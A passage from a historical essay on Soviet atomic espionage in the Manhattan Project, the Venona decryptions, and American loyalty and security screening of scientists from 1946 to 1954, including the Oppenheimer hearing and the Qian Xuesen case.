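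Fuchs also had a reputation for scrupulously following security rules. In November 1947 he returned to Washington as a British delegate to a conference on which wartime secrets the three countries could release. The new US Atomic Energy Commission, which had replaced the Manhattan District, again cleared him at Britain's request without asking the FBI to investigate. On the same trip he spent 70 minutes at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, whose rules allowed him to see only two instruments that had already been described in a physics journal. The laboratory's precautions worked, but he had already given away far more important secrets.

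MI5 investigated Fuchs again when he took a job at Harwell. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, the investigation covered the pre-war allegations of Communist activity and found nothing incriminating.

### Gouzenko and Nunn May

Nunn May was the first of the six to be caught. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, exposed him after defecting to Canada in September 1945 with papers that revealed a spy ring. Nunn May was the only member of the ring who had passed atomic secrets.

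Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, joined his country's bomb programme in 1942 and moved to Montreal in January 1943. He visited the Chicago laboratory three times in 1944 and learned about the problems engineers had solved in building the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Soviet officers at the Ottawa embassy approached him because they knew he was both a Communist and an atomic scientist. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history published by the US Energy Department, he passed on what he had learned in February 1945. He also handed over small samples of two kinds of uranium.

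Britain had vouched for Nunn May as it had for Fuchs, and the Americans made no inquiries of their own. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy describes him as a devoted but secret Communist before the war, and does not say that any official knew this when he was cleared. He was arrested in early 1946, confessed and received a ten-year sentence. He claimed that most of his information was about to become public. The committee's staff did not believe him, because he'd had access to far more than anyone had published even by 1951.

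Gouzenko's defection might also have exposed Fuchs. Time's *Worse Than Murder* reports that Fuchs's name was in a notebook among the Canadian spy papers, but that for a long time nobody saw its significance. Fuchs remained free for another four years. A name in a notebook is weak evidence by itself, though it would have looked more suspicious beside the Gestapo report.

### How Venona exposed Fuchs

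Venona was the codename for an American project, later joined by the British, to read Soviet intelligence cables that the Army had collected during the war. Soviet clerks first used a codebook to turn a message into numbers, then added random digits, called a key, from a printed pad. A message encrypted this way is unbreakable if clerks use each key only once. But during the war the Soviets printed some pages of the pads twice, so two different messages could have the same key.

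If P₁ and P₂ are the coded messages, K is the shared key, and C₁ and C₂ are the versions the Soviets sent, then:

*C₁ = P₁ + K and C₂ = P₂ + K, so C₁ − C₂ = P₁ − P₂*

Subtracting one message from the other removes the key. Codebreakers still had to work out the two messages from the difference between them and reconstruct the codebook, which took years and left many gaps. Even the messages they could read usually referred to a spy only by a cover name, so analysts had to compare what a cable revealed about a source's job, travels and documents with the records of real people. In August 1947 the codebreaker Meredith Gardner wrote a study of the cover names found by then. The study is listed in the CIA's *The American Response to Soviet Espionage*, a collection of documents from the period.

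One cable showed that a source called REST had passed on a scientific paper in June 1944. The FBI asked the Atomic Energy Commission for the paper, and in late August 1949 received a copy listing Fuchs as the author. AFSA (1950), a memorandum from the American military codebreaking agency, confirms that the FBI and British intelligence identified REST as Fuchs that month. The historian John Earl Haynes explains in *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) that few senior scientists had moved from Columbia to Los Alamos, which narrowed the search.

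The FBI then told the British what else it knew about Fuchs. His name was in the Canadian notebook and on a list of Communists and Soviet agents in a captured German document, and his sister in Massachusetts had married a man who had belonged to the Communist Party. None of this had led investigators to Fuchs, but it added to their suspicion once they had his name.

Coldspur explains that prosecutors needed a confession because the cables were too sensitive a source to use in a trial. The British promoted Fuchs to avoid alarming him while they investigated. William Skardon of MI5 then interviewed him several times, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. A court sentenced him to 14 years on 1 March, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), by the British government's historians.

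### From Fuchs to Greenglass

Fuchs could describe his American courier but did not know his name. The FBI already suspected Harry Gold, a chemist, of industrial espionage. Gold denied everything until agents searching his home found a map of Santa Fe, the nearest city to Los Alamos. He then confessed and told them he had also collected information from a soldier in Albuquerque. The soldier's address led the FBI to Greenglass, whom it arrested in June 1950.

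Greenglass was an Army machinist who made moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that compressed the plutonium in the bomb. He had joined the Young Communist League in New York in 1938, at 16, and his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg ran a large Soviet spy network. Haynes says that Army counterintelligence identified Rosenberg as a Communist Party member at some point in the war, and that he lost a job at an electronics firm because of it. Nobody seems to have connected this with Greenglass, whom the Army had drafted and sent where it needed a machinist.

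Compartmentalisation kept Greenglass from knowing that he was helping to build an atomic bomb until his wife, Ruth, told him. Soviet intelligence had already found out about the project and briefed the Rosenbergs, who told Ruth. Greenglass was still able to learn much more than his job required. He gave Gold sketches of the lens moulds, and later supplied a diagram of the bomb and a list of people at Los Alamos who might be willing to spy.

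The Soviets had made a mistake by sending one courier, Gold, to two spies at the same laboratory. Fuchs and Greenglass did not know about each other, but Gold knew about both, so Fuchs's confession led to Gold and then to Greenglass. Greenglass named Julius Rosenberg and received a 15-year sentence. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were executed in 1953.

### Why Hall never stood trial

Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was recommended for the project by his professors and worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. In the autumn of 1944, aged 19, he went to New York on leave, sought out Soviet intelligence and offered his help. He described the implosion design and other parts of the work, and his reports helped the Soviets check what Fuchs had told them. Hall was a Communist and had been active in labour organising as a student, but it is unclear whether Army investigators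 knew this when he was hired.

Venona led the FBI to Hall in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing when agents questioned him. OSTI says the government quietly dropped the matter because it was unwilling to reveal Venona in open court and Hall had apparently stopped spying. The FBI had no other good evidence. Wellerstein points out that Hall had used a different courier from Fuchs and Greenglass, so Gold could not testify against him.

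The secret Venona cables were therefore useful only against people who confessed. Fuchs confessed after MI5 confronted him, which gave prosecutors a case that did not depend on the cables. Hall did not confess and remained free. His spying became public in the mid-1990s, when the US government released the cables.

The secrecy also failed to hide Venona from the Soviet government. William Weisband, a Russian linguist at the Army codebreaking centre where Gardner worked, was a Soviet agent, and by 1948 he had told Moscow that the Americans were reading its messages. The Soviets could change their ciphers, but they could not take back the wartime cables the Army had already collected, so the codebreakers were still able to identify Fuchs in 1949.

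Weisband came under suspicion in 1950, when a man whom Venona had exposed named him as a former Soviet contact. He never admitted spying and was never charged with it, but he spent a year in prison for contempt after failing to appear before a grand jury. His case is the clearest example in this period of leak prevention failing against a hostile insider, because the Soviet Union learned of Venona even though the Americans kept it secret from the courts, the public and most of their own government.

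In the early 1950s, American officials could not be sure how much Weisband had revealed, and a trial would have shown the Soviets exactly which messages the Americans could read. But the officials already had reason to think Moscow knew that some of its messages were being read. In hindsight, keeping that secret out of court had less benefit than it seemed to at the time.

### Seborer and Koval

Seborer, an electrical engineer, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. His job involved the wiring of the bomb's explosive trigger, so he may have had information that Fuchs and Hall did not. Historians do not know what he passed on. The FBI learned of his spying in the mid-1950s, after he had left the United States for the Soviet bloc. Klehr and Haynes made the case public in 2019 after finding it in declassified FBI files. Members of his family helped him spy, but it is unclear what Army investigators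 knew about them.

Koval comes closest to the popular idea of a trained undercover agent. He was born in the United States to Communist parents, who moved the family to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. He took an engineering degree in Moscow, and Soviet military intelligence recruited him and sent him back to America. He used his real name, but invented a story to cover his years abroad and left the Moscow degree off his Army forms. The Army drafted him, gave him further engineering training because he scored well on technical tests, and, by luck, assigned him to the bomb project. He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Ohio.

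This account comes from Haynes, who warns that little reliable information has emerged about Soviet military intelligence, so it is uncertain how much Koval passed on. He left the Army in 1946 and later returned to Moscow, and the FBI did not discover he was a spy until years afterwards. The Army might have exposed him by calling his supposed schools or employers for the missing years, but it either did not call or did not find the gap.

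### Would a ban on Communists have stopped them?

All the spies whose motives we know were Communists or had strong Soviet sympathies, but security officers could have enforced a ban on people with Communist ties only where they knew about those ties.

| Spy | Communist tie | What officials knew | Likely effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | German party member | Britain had the Gestapo report | Stops him if officials believe the report |
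| Nunn May | Secret party member before the war | Apparently nothing | None without a better inquiry |
| Greenglass | Youth league member; Communist relatives | The Army identified his brother-in-law during the war | Stops him if the ban covers in-laws and someone makes the connection |
| Hall | Communist as a student | Unclear | Depends on inquiries at Harvard |
| Seborer | Relatives helped him spy | Unclear | Unclear |
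| Koval | Communist parents; lived in the Soviet Union | A false account of those years | None unless someone checks the account |

The ban on Communists might have stopped Fuchs and Greenglass, given the information officials are known to have had. It would have stopped at least five of the six spies if officials had known everything about them. Most of that difference would have come from better investigation. For example, an official who had discovered Koval's Moscow degree would have had reason to refuse him even without the ban.

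The Gestapo report is the hardest item to judge fairly. We now know it was right, but in 1941 it was an unverified accusation by a hostile police force against a man who had fled from it. Attlee had a point when he said that the Gestapo accused everybody of being a Communist. Rejecting Fuchs on that evidence alone would have been unreasonable, but the report was a good reason to ask more questions. Gold testified that after the war in Europe, Fuchs worried that British troops would find his Gestapo file in Kiel, unaware that Britain had received the allegation more than ten years earlier.

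The ban would also have excluded Oppenheimer, because of his past donations and his family's Communist ties. It would have excluded his brother Frank, a physicist who worked on uranium separation, and Philip Morrison, a former party member who helped assemble the plutonium core of the Nagasaki bomb. OSTI notes that many physicists belonged to the Communist Party before the war and that only some members were willing to spy. Fuchs was useful to the project too, and Bethe called him one of the most valuable men in the division.

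A ban on people with Communist ties might affect many innocent people. About 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian projects. If, hypothetically, 1% of them had some Communist tie, the ban would remove 2,000 people. Even if all six spies were among them, 1,994 of those removed, or 99.7%, would be innocent. If there were really 20 spies and the ban removed them all, 99% of those removed would still be innocent.

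The Soviets could also have adapted to a strict ban. According to Haynes, the KGB (then under other names) usually avoided recruiting American Communists as sources until the early 1940s, because it expected the FBI to look at them first. A ban would have given Soviet recruiters another reason to look for people without a political record.

A narrower policy might have worked better. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that only a few hundred people could have given Russia sweeping information of vital importance. The Army could have investigated all of them in depth, including the British, without automatically rejecting anyone for past politics. This would have had a good chance of raising questions about Fuchs, who did the most damage. It would probably have missed Greenglass and Koval, whose jobs were too junior for that group.

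### Groves's defence and the other explanations

Groves had to explain the failure to Congress after the war. Alex Wellerstein reports in his 2021 history of nuclear secrecy that Groves said his security system was designed mainly to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to root out disloyalty.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that the Army had spread its security effort across the whole workforce, because even someone who knew very little could alert the Axis to the project's existence. This left too little for screening the few people who knew a great deal. Wellerstein adds that Groves was also trying to keep the project from politicians and the public, and worried that Congress might cut off funding or investigate him. Leak cases greatly outnumbered suspected espionage cases in the wartime counts, which fits this account.

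But Groves's defence is incomplete. Even if he was right about the system's purpose, he had helped choose it. His officers were also looking for disloyalty, and they found it at Berkeley. They were much less successful when a spy avoided known Communists or when another government had supplied the clearance.

The FBI instead attributed the failure to an April 1943 agreement that barred it from investigating people on the bomb project unless the Army asked. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put this agreement first among the reasons it gave for the failure. The FBI and the Army did cooperate badly. Haynes describes how teams from both agencies, each following the Berkeley chemist Martin Kamen, met at the door of the restaurant where he was having lunch with a Soviet officer.

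It is less clear that the FBI would have caught the spies. A press report of February 1950, *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*, records J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, as saying that the project had not notified him about Fuchs at the time. But FBI records show that the Army gave the Bureau Fuchs's name in March 1944, after the Bureau asked who was in the British mission, and told it when he moved to Los Alamos. The Army did not request an investigation, and the division of responsibility discouraged the FBI from starting one. Rivalry may have kept the Americans from taking a second look at Fuchs, but it does not explain why the British cleared him.

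The shortage of scientists explains more about Fuchs's recruitment than about Greenglass's or Koval's, since the project could have found another machinist or radiation technician. Peierls needed a capable theorist and persuaded officials to tell Fuchs the secret, and ministries let Fuchs start before MI5 had finished vetting him. American scientists believed that they could not have built the bomb in time without British and Canadian help, so Groves had a strong reason to accept British assurances about Fuchs. The committee's staff thought that wartime urgency in a three-nation partnership was probably the greatest cause of the failure.

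Lansdale remembered that Army intelligence regarded Russia as an enemy from the start, but Haynes says that in practice American counterintelligence put the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, fourth after Germany, Japan and Italy. The alliance also helped some of the spies justify what they did, because they told themselves that an ally deserved to share the information. Fuchs believed that the West was deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death.

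The main failure in Fuchs's case was that two governments trusted a clearance neither had properly tested, and in Koval's case it was that nobody checked his false history. Groves's focus on leaks made both failures more likely, but it was not the only cause of either.

### How much time did the spies save the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Its design was almost identical to that of the plutonium bomb the Americans had tested in July 1945. Spies clearly helped, but nobody can know how long the Soviets would have taken without them.

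| Source | Estimate of time saved |
|---|---|
| Groves and Oppenheimer, 1950 | About one year, from Fuchs alone |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months |
| OSTI | At least 12 to 18 months |
| David Holloway | Two to three years |
| Michael Gordin | Possibly none |

The committee's figure covers Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked in Canada and fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. Its staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets learned from spies by the end of 1945. This is a rough guide at best, because the two countries had different factories, supplies and scientists.

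Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, had much better evidence when he wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The figure of two to three years comes from estimates he cites that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. He also stresses that Soviet physicists were already strong, which is why they could make good use of what they received.

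Gordin is more doubtful in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). Soviet scientists checked and rechecked the stolen designs rather than simply copying them, partly because the information might have been false. He thinks this took so much work that it is an open question whether they saved any time, though he accepts that spying "surely saved much uncertainty". Wellerstein also considers the time saved hard to measure, and points out that most of the work in making a bomb is producing the uranium or plutonium. The spies supplied some information about that, but the Soviets still had to build the plants.

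Gordin's argument is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it is probably overstated. Checking a design that works is usually easier than finding one, and the Soviets had reports from several people to compare. Spies also told them which methods had failed. The Americans built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, before they learned that gaseous diffusion was far superior. Manson Benedict, who led process development for the company designing the diffusion plant, thought Fuchs's information on the plant could have saved the Soviets years of development.

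Official publications also helped the Soviet programme. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, a history of the project. Groves had approved it partly to define what people could discuss and so reduce further leaks. Soviet engineers used it as a general guide to separating uranium and filled some of the gaps with the spies' reports. It is therefore hard to say how much of the saving came from espionage alone.

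Some of the spies contributed more than others. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked four spies, placing Fuchs far above the rest and Greenglass last. Greenglass could not supply a formula for the explosive lenses when a Soviet official asked for one, and Gold's superior later decided that he was not worth a second visit. The committee did not know about Hall, Seborer or Koval, so its ranking omits half of the six.

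Getting the bomb even slightly sooner may have mattered. Haynes argues that the bomb helped persuade Stalin to let North Korea invade the South in 1950, after he had refused for several years. Stalin gave two other reasons: the Communist victory in China, and a speech in which the American secretary of state had left South Korea out of the area the United States would protect.

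## Loyalty screening of American scientists, 1946–1954

In July 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The authorities had caught Nunn May by then, but none of the spies at Los Alamos. Over the next eight years the government investigated millions of people for disloyalty, most of whom had never worked with atomic secrets.

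Scientists faced several kinds of screening at once. According to Physics Today's *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, those on classified projects could lose their clearance and with it their research, while government employees had to pass a loyalty check or lose their jobs. Congressional committees could investigate both groups, and many universities adopted their own loyalty standards.

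### The test in the Atomic Energy Act

Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* covered both leaks and screening. It defined "restricted data" as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel for power, unless the Commission decided that the information was safe to publish. Someone who disclosed such data intending to injure the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. The section also directed the Commission to encourage the free exchange of ideas, because science depended on it.

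The Act required the FBI to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of each person who would work for the Commission or see restricted data in a contractor's laboratory. The Commission then had to determine that giving a contractor's employee access "will not endanger the common defense or security".

Section 10 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated associations separately from loyalty, so someone whose loyalty nobody doubted could still fail because of a friend or relative. It did not explain how much weight to give character, associations and loyalty. It also let people whom the Manhattan District had already admitted keep their access until the FBI could investigate them. The new test therefore applied mainly to new applicants at first, although several spies had got in under the old one. Fuchs avoided it because the Commission again accepted Britain's assurance about him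 in 1947.

### Truman's loyalty order

President Harry Truman extended loyalty screening to the whole civilian government in March 1947. Under Executive Order 9835, investigators checked every applicant against the files of the FBI, military intelligence, the police and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and could ask schools and former employers about them. Departments also sent the FBI the names of all their current employees. Anything in the checks that cast doubt on an applicant's loyalty led to a full investigation.

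An employee charged with disloyalty had a right to a hearing before a board of at least three people from the same department, and could bring a lawyer and call witnesses. The employee could then appeal to the head of the department and, after that, to a central Loyalty Review Board, which could only give advice. Officials could deny employees access to the evidence, as the Foreign Service Journal (2020) says, but its claim that employees had no right to counsel is wrong.

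The FBI could withhold an informant's name even from the department deciding an employee's case, as long as it described the informant well enough for officials to judge the information and stated in writing that secrecy was essential. The department only had to make the charges as specific as it thought security allowed. The FBI had a sensible reason to protect its sources, since an informant inside the Communist Party would be useless once named. But an employee who did not know the accuser could not show that the accuser was mistaken or had a grudge, which made it harder to find out whether the accusation was true.

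To dismiss someone, officials needed "reasonable grounds" for believing the person was disloyal. The evidence could include spying or sabotage, but also membership of or "sympathetic association" with any group the attorney general had listed as subversive. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard to a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty.

In an Indiana Law Journal review of a book on the programme, Kalven relays the book's finding that members of the hearing boards worked conscientiously and without the "animus of the witch hunter". He concludes that their good will had not greatly improved matters. This seems right, because even a fair-minded board had to rely on witnesses it could not question.

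### From disloyalty to security risk

*Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) replaced Truman's test with a broader one. Department heads now had to ensure that employing each person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Investigators looked for drunkenness, drug addiction, serious mental illness, dishonesty, "sexual perversion" (which in practice mostly meant homosexuality) and anything that might expose the person to blackmail, any of which could disqualify a loyal person.

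| Year | Rule | What officials had to decide | Result if they were unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Atomic Energy Act | Access will not endanger defence or security | No access |
| 1947 | Truman's order | There are reasonable grounds to believe the person is disloyal | The person stays |
| 1951 | Truman's amendment | There is a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty | The person goes |
| 1953 | Eisenhower's order | Employment is clearly consistent with national security | The person goes |

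Some of the wider grounds made sense for people with access to secrets. A spy who works for money or under threat may have no political record, and Truman's order gave investigators little reason to look for such spies. But Eisenhower applied the same standard to every department, though he let the depth of the first investigation vary with the damage someone could do in the job. Sensitive positions normally required a full field investigation from the start. For other jobs, investigators could begin with basic checks and go further if these turned up anything worrying.

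Under Truman's order, a deliberate disclosure counted against an employee if the circumstances suggested disloyalty. Eisenhower's order dropped that condition and also counted wilful disregard of security regulations against employees. A scientist who ignored a rule he thought pointless could now come before the same officials who judged suspected spies.

Eisenhower told departments to review everyone who had been fully investigated under the old order, and to decide the case again if the earlier standard had been less strict. Some employees who had already cleared their names had to do so again. He also closed the Loyalty Review Board to new appeals, so the department that brought the charges normally made the final decision.

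### What the programmes found

The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* quotes a scholarly estimate that over five million federal workers were screened between 1947 and 1956, with 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations. The five million must include a lot of staff turnover, because *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)* puts the number of employees affected by Truman's order at over two million. Another common count for the Truman programme alone is over three million people investigated and just over 300 dismissed.

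By the larger figures, about 54 people in every 100,000 lost their jobs and another 240 resigned. The resignations are hard to interpret. Some people probably left to avoid a hearing they expected to lose, and others because they could not afford a lawyer or did not want to answer questions about their friends. A spy might also have resigned quietly. The estimate does not show how many people the boards formally charged.

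The loyalty programmes seem to have found no spies or almost none, though there is no official total. In 1950 Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate subcommittee that the investigations had not uncovered a single case of espionage. The programmes may have deterred some people from spying, or removed someone who would have become a spy later, but nobody can count such cases.

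There were still spies among the government employees covered by Truman's order. Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, was passing FBI information to the Soviet Union when agents arrested her in 1949. Weisband was working at the Army's codebreaking centre, where he had betrayed Venona. Investigators found both through Venona, not through a loyalty board.

### Gellhorn's study of the scientists

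Walter Gellhorn's *Security, Loyalty, and Science* (1950) was the best contemporary study of how screening affected science. Gellhorn, a law professor at Columbia University, spent two years on the research and interviewed scientists, administrators, defence officials and educators. The book was one of nine studies of how federal and state governments were trying to control subversion. The Rockefeller Foundation approved $110,000 for the series in 1948, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation and Civil Liberties during the Early Cold War*.

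*Too Much Security?* (Ratner, 1950), a Harvard Crimson review of Gellhorn's book, summarises its main findings. Gellhorn thought that the preoccupation with loyalty had discouraged many able people from doing research for the government and had dangerously weakened scientists' morale. Officials had turned scientists away over the remotest connections with unorthodox political movements. Some of those the government dismissed went on to make significant discoveries for other employers.

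Gellhorn also criticised the rules restricting information. Government laboratories sometimes duplicated each other's work because they had such trouble communicating, and a private group might openly publish a discovery that the government had classified. He wanted to confine the security programme to research closely connected with national defence, and to make officials justify any tighter rule before adopting it.

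Other evidence supports him on recruitment, though none of it is very strong. In March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities publicly attacked Edward Condon, the physicist who had left Los Alamos after a month and now directed the National Bureau of Standards. Time reported that the attack had helped to scare other valuable scientists away from government jobs. A group of scientists who had worked on the bomb commissioned a survey on this from the National Opinion Research Center and presented the results as proof. The group had an obvious interest in the answer, but it did hire professional pollsters.

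Screening also affected scientists who held no secrets. In 1948 the plant geneticist Lewis Stadler applied for a passport and, to his surprise, was refused. He went to Washington to find out why, obtained the attorney general's list of subversive organisations, and found that neither of the groups in question was on it. The Agriculture Department, not the State Department, had made the decision under the loyalty programme. Such a mistake could do a lot of harm to his research and was very unlikely to protect atomic secrets.

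Gellhorn's interviews were a good way to learn how screening worked and what scientists thought of it. They could not show how many people would have joined the government without it, because industry and universities were also competing for scientists, and secrecy puts some researchers off even without political screening. His claim that the loyalty investigations had found no spies agrees with Richardson's testimony, but the investigations could have missed spies, and he could not have known about the evidence from Venona. Ratner reports that Gellhorn thought the Fuchs case justified intensive measures against espionage rather than against unorthodox opinions, which was a reasonable conclusion from what was public in 1950.

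### The Oppenheimer hearing

By 1953 Oppenheimer no longer ran a laboratory, but he was still a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission had reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep the clearance that Groves had ordered in wartime. He had since made enemies by advising against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Commission suspended his clearance the following month, and he asked for a hearing.

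A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Time's *The Atom* describes its members as Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, a retired businessman; and Ward Evans, a retired chemistry professor. They read transcripts and FBI reports and listened to witnesses, but Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see much of the secret material the board had read.

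Groves's testimony shows how far the test had changed. Asked whether he would clear Oppenheimer now, he consulted the Atomic Energy Act. He took it to mean that the Commission must refuse clearance to anyone who might reasonably be presumed a danger, whether the chance was 5% or 10%, and that the person's past achievements and usefulness did not count. On that interpretation, Groves said, "I would not clear Dr. Oppenheimer today." He was thinking mainly of Oppenheimer's past associations, which Groves had known about in 1943.

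We can write the difference as a simple rule. Suppose a loyal person with access is worth *V* to the programme, a hostile one would do harm *H*, and *p* is the chance that this person is hostile. Clearing the person makes sense when:

*(1 − p) × V > p × H, or in other words p < V / (V + H)*

If the harm would be nine times the value, officials should clear anyone whose chance of being hostile is below 10%. In 1943 Groves considered Oppenheimer essential, so *V* was very large and he could accept some risk. On his reading of the Act, *V* was zero, and any real risk was too much. If officials applied that rule to a hundred people who each had a 5% chance of being dangerous, they would expect to turn away 95 harmless people in order to stop five dangerous ones. (The formula ignores the useful work that a spy does for the programme, which in Fuchs's case was considerable.)

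The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, with Evans dissenting. The majority found that he was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but objected to his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, among other things. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's records, Oppenheimer waived his right to a further review and asked the commissioners to decide quickly. The commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's deputy on the bomb project, recommended refusing him clearance.

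Nichols applied both of the newer tests and concluded that restoring Oppenheimer's clearance would endanger defence and security, and would not be "clearly consistent" with national security. Unlike Groves, he also considered Oppenheimer's usefulness. The Atomic Energy Commission quotes his view that Oppenheimer had been essential during the war but had become less valuable, partly because other scientists had grown more skilled. On this account, the law had changed and the government also had less to lose by refusing him.

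The commissioners voted four to one against Oppenheimer on 29 June 1954, a day before his contract as a consultant expired. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the majority argued that disloyalty was only one possible reason to refuse clearance under the Act, and found "fundamental defects in his 'character'". They did not rely on his views about the hydrogen bomb. They pointed out that no board had previously weighed the evidence against him on the basis of sworn testimony. That was a fair reason to hold a hearing, but the evidence was not new. Most of it concerned his associations before and during the war and the story he had told Pash about Chevalier in 1943, which he had long since admitted was false.

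A few facts were more recent. For example, Oppenheimer had seen Chevalier again in Paris in December 1953. Chevalier had once sounded him out on behalf of the Soviets, so a security officer could legitimately ask about their friendship. It is harder to see what refusing the clearance protected, since Oppenheimer already knew the secrets and his contract had one day left. In 2022 the Department of Energy vacated the decision, citing a flawed process.

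Scientists worried that the decision would make association with Oppenheimer itself grounds for suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that its University of Illinois chapter predicted physicists would soon face such charges. Another chapter objected that the board should have considered the advantages of keeping a man of such proven ability, a consideration that Groves thought the law had excluded. The FAS's *Security Program Under Attack* (1955) describes "alarm and resentment" at the main American scientific association's meeting in Berkeley that winter over injustices in the system.

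### Qian Xuesen

Unlike Oppenheimer, who lost his influence but stayed in the United States, the Chinese rocket scientist Qian Xuesen took his skills to another country. Qian had come to America as a student in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. During the war he had a clearance and did secret work for the American military, which sent him to Germany in 1945 to question captured rocket engineers.

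In June 1950 the FBI accused Qian Xuesen of belonging to a Communist Party group in Pasadena in the late 1930s, and the Army withdrew his clearance. Former police officers who had infiltrated the party linked him to its membership records. He had also been friendly with Sidney Weinbaum, a chemist who went to prison for perjury after denying membership. Qian admitted attending social gatherings with these people but denied joining the party. Party membership would not have shown that he was a spy, and no public evidence shows that he passed secrets to China or anyone else while he worked in America.

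Unable to continue his research, Qian prepared to leave for China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officials detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation as a former Communist, but would not let him leave because he knew too much about rockets. For five years he had to stay in the Los Angeles area while his knowledge went out of date. In 1955, during talks over Americans held in China, the United States let him leave.

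China put Qian in charge of its new missile research institute the next year. He led the development of its ballistic missiles, and in 1966 China successfully tested one with a nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, who had been under-secretary of the Navy when the case began, called forcing Qian out the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

Qian's later career is weak evidence that he was already loyal to China when he lost his clearance, because he chose it after five years of confinement. He might have gone home anyway, as many Chinese scientists did after 1949, and China would probably have built missiles without him, though more slowly. It seems clear that withdrawing his clearance did not keep his knowledge from a rival. Some of that knowledge may have become obsolete during the delay, but China mainly needed someone who could train engineers and organise a programme, and he could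 still do both.

### Was the screening too much or too late?

One of the two main interpretations of this period is that the government punished people for their opinions when the real danger had largely passed. Macmillan's *Red Scare*, a textbook account, explains that American counterintelligence had dismantled or disrupted the professional Soviet spying operation, and that most of the well-connected amateurs had moved on to other careers. Historians therefore doubt that there was much Soviet espionage in the United States after 1947, the year the loyalty programme began.

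In their 1999 book on Venona, Haynes and Klehr counted 349 people living in the United States whom the cables showed to have had covert relationships with Soviet intelligence. They argue that the American Communist Party had helped to recruit many of these people, so officials had good reason to see party membership as a security problem. In their view, the threat was real and the government's great failure was neglecting it during the war. But they regard Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations as mostly reckless and wrong.

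The National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *German Espionage Ring Captured*, supports the charge of neglect. In 1944 Army intelligence listed 86 officers and 1,230 enlisted people whose commitment to Communism it considered strong enough to endanger security. Its chief saw a good case for action but thought that raising the matter might offend Russia and cause a scandal in an election year. That December the Army told commanders not to act against suspected Communists without a specific finding that they were more loyal to the party than to the United States. The secret order soon leaked to the press, and a House committee strongly criticised it.

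This is good evidence that politics affected wartime screening, but not that the soldiers on the list were spies. The history also suggests, without much proof, that a Communist-inspired campaign was behind the cuts to Army intelligence. The Army's 1944 standard had some merit because it made officials decide whether a person would put the party first, which is much more relevant to whether they might spy than an old membership or a friend's politics.

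The two interpretations can be reconciled fairly easily because they mostly concern different years. Officials should have investigated people like Fuchs and Greenglass more thoroughly before letting them into the bomb programme. Screening millions of federal workers after 1947 could not undo that mistake, and it spread investigators across a much larger group in which spies were probably rarer. The Coplon and Weisband cases show that the danger remained, but they are a better argument for counterintelligence than for loyalty boards.

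Few people could have made this comparison at the time, because the strongest evidence was secret. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Moynihan, made this argument in its 1997 report. *Secrecy*, the report's historical essay, quotes the intelligence historians Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner on the "political and social price" of concealing the Venona messages. Anti-Communists suspected that the government was leaving known spies at large, while critics of the loyalty campaign suspected that it was making scapegoats of people such as Julius Rosenberg. If the messages had been public, anti-Communists would have had to accept that many of the people they accused did not appear in them, and the critics would have had to accept that Rosenberg did.

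Truman always insisted that Republicans had invented the loyalty issue and that wartime espionage had been insignificant, but he may not have known the evidence. Benson and Warner infer that he either never heard about Venona or did not grasp its importance, though they found no definitive proof either way. If he never heard about it, Moscow knew more about Venona than the president who set up the loyalty programme.

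The benefits of publishing the Venona cables are easy to exaggerate. Many cover names remained unidentified, and McCarthy's supporters could have used the gaps to accuse almost anyone. Benson and Warner themselves consider continued secrecy "not illogical", given the Korean War and the risk of war with the Soviet Union. But officials could have told more people without publishing anything. The CIA did not learn about Venona until 1952, because the cables showed that Soviet agents had thoroughly infiltrated its wartime predecessor, and the Army and the FBI feared that some might still be there.

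## Trusted insiders and the polygraph after 1979

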